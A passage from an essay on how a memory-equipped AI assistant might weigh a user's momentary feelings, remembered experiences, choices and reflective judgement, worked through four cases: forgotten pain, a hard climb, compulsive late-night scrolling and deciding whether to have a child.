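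Questions can also cause unpleasant feelings. In surveys by Bernheim and colleagues, people reported that such feelings led them to avoid spending time on decisions about their money, health and careers. Setting aside time for those decisions brought on similar feelings, so an assistant cannot avoid the problem by first asking whether now is a good time. But people also expected to benefit more from measures to improve their behaviour when taking part was voluntary, so many evidently want to make fewer decisions while keeping the right to make them.

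A saved answer can serve both wishes if the assistant reviews it from time to time. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes periodic prompts to check whether stored information still reflects the goals a person wants the assistant to prioritize.

### Four test cases

When signals conflict, the assistant can act on one of them, show the person the conflict and ask, or leave the matter alone. The table shows the action each signal would support in four cases.

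| Case | Momentary affect | Remembered utility | Choice | Reflective judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour of pain she will remember, or ten she will forget | One hour | Ten hours | Usually one hour, if she decides beforehand | Unknown until she considers it |
| Another hard climb | Stay at home | Go | Go | Probably go |
| Scrolling every night | Stop, if something else would feel better | Indifferent | Continue | Perhaps cut down |
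| Having a child | Depends on who she becomes | Not yet available | None so far | May differ before and after |

**Pain that she will forget.** Shardlow and colleagues adapted the first case from Parfit, asking 325 people to imagine a disease with two equally effective treatments. One caused an hour of intense pain that the patient would remember, and the other caused ten hours that she would forget completely. If every hour hurts equally, the ten hours are better only if remembering the single hour is as bad as nine more hours of pain. Of the people who imagined that the treatment was still to come, 19 of 163 (12%) preferred the ten hours, compared with 55 of 162 (34%) who imagined that it was already over. In a second experiment, also about past pain, 29 of 89 people preferred the ten hours. Ten of those 29 said their main reason was that pain they could not remember had, in some sense,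 not happened to them.

An assistant that had to guess before the treatment should therefore choose one hour, even though remembered utility favors the ten hours. It will seldom have to guess. A wrong decision would add nine hours of agony, the patient has time to answer, and the doctor needs her consent anyway. If she has already been through the ten hours and forgotten them, she has nothing left to decide, and showing her the record would only tell her that she had suffered. The assistant should not bring it up unless she asks. Better still, it could find out beforehand whether she would want to know.

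Suppose someone rates six hours of climbing at −2 per hour and half an hour at the summit at +5 per hour. Her total is −12 + 2.5 = −9.5. A week later she calls it the best day of her year and asks the assistant to plan another. If each recollection gives her five minutes at +3 per hour, it adds 0.25, so she would have to think back 38 times to bring the total to zero. She may expect to recall it that often, but people overestimate how often they will look back. The total may not matter to her, because she may value having done something difficult.

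The assistant should just plan the climb, even though acting on her ratings would mean sending her to a spa. She is choosing from memory, as the students in the spring-break study seem to have done, but she presumably remembers that climbing is hard, so she would learn little from seeing the ratings. The assistant should, however, tell her about anything in the record that she may have forgotten and would want to know, such as that her knee hurt for three weeks after a previous climb.

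**Compulsive scrolling.** If the assistant acted on the scroller's choices, it would queue more videos. That is the worst option if her behaviour no longer reflects what she enjoys, much as wanting and liking partly diverged in the trials of relationship-seeking AI. Blocking the app to act on her stated wish would be presumptuous, because she may have spoken out of guilt and she never mentioned a block.

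*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) proposes that a user's current intent should take precedence over her past preferences. This rule works well for someone who usually likes spicy food but wants soup tonight. But it would override every resolution the scroller made, because at eleven at night her current intent is always to scroll.

The assistant should raise the subject once, when she is neither tired nor guilty. It could show her the hours, her mood ratings from before and during scrolling, and the finding that she mostly regretted the sessions in which the next video started by itself. Then it could offer modest changes, such as turning off automatic playback or adding a ten-minute delay before the app opens. If she wants a stricter lock, the assistant should ask in advance what to do if she demands her phone back at midnight. She should still be able to cancel the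 arrangement the next morning.

If she had never said she wanted to scroll less, the assistant would have a much weaker reason to bring up her scrolling, because low ratings and late nights are consistent with a habit that cheers her up slightly after a bad day.

Villiger discusses the decision to have a child. People cannot know what parenthood will be like for them until they try it, and it may change what they care about. A personal record shows how often someone watches videos of babies and what she writes to her friends about their children. But we can't use these facts to predict how she would find parenthood without a generalisation, such as that people who watch more baby videos get more out of being parents. If the generalisation comes from other people, it reflects their values and may not fit hers. Her own past could also supply one, but it would rest on decisions that were nothing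 like this one.

Perfect prediction would not settle whether she should have a child either. Suppose having a child has a value of −2 by her present preferences and +5 by those she would have as a parent. If her future preferences get weight w and her present ones get 1 − w, the total is 5w − 2(1 − w), which is positive when w is above 2/7, or about 0.29. Villiger points out that the right weight is a normative question, which AI cannot answer by prediction. Waiting for her later endorsement does not help, since she might end up glad of her decision whether or not she had a child.

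The assistant could not justify acting on any one signal here, even through quiet influence such as filling her feed with happy families. Smaller changes of taste, such as taking up the piano, are easier to reverse because she can try a few months of lessons and stop. If she asks for help deciding about children, the assistant can collect accounts from parents and from people who decided against having children, in circumstances like hers. It can ask what she is afraid of losing. It can also gently point out conflicts in her own record, for instance if she tells her mother one thing and her friends another. If she has never mentioned children to the assistant, it should not raise the subject, even if she has watched many baby videos.
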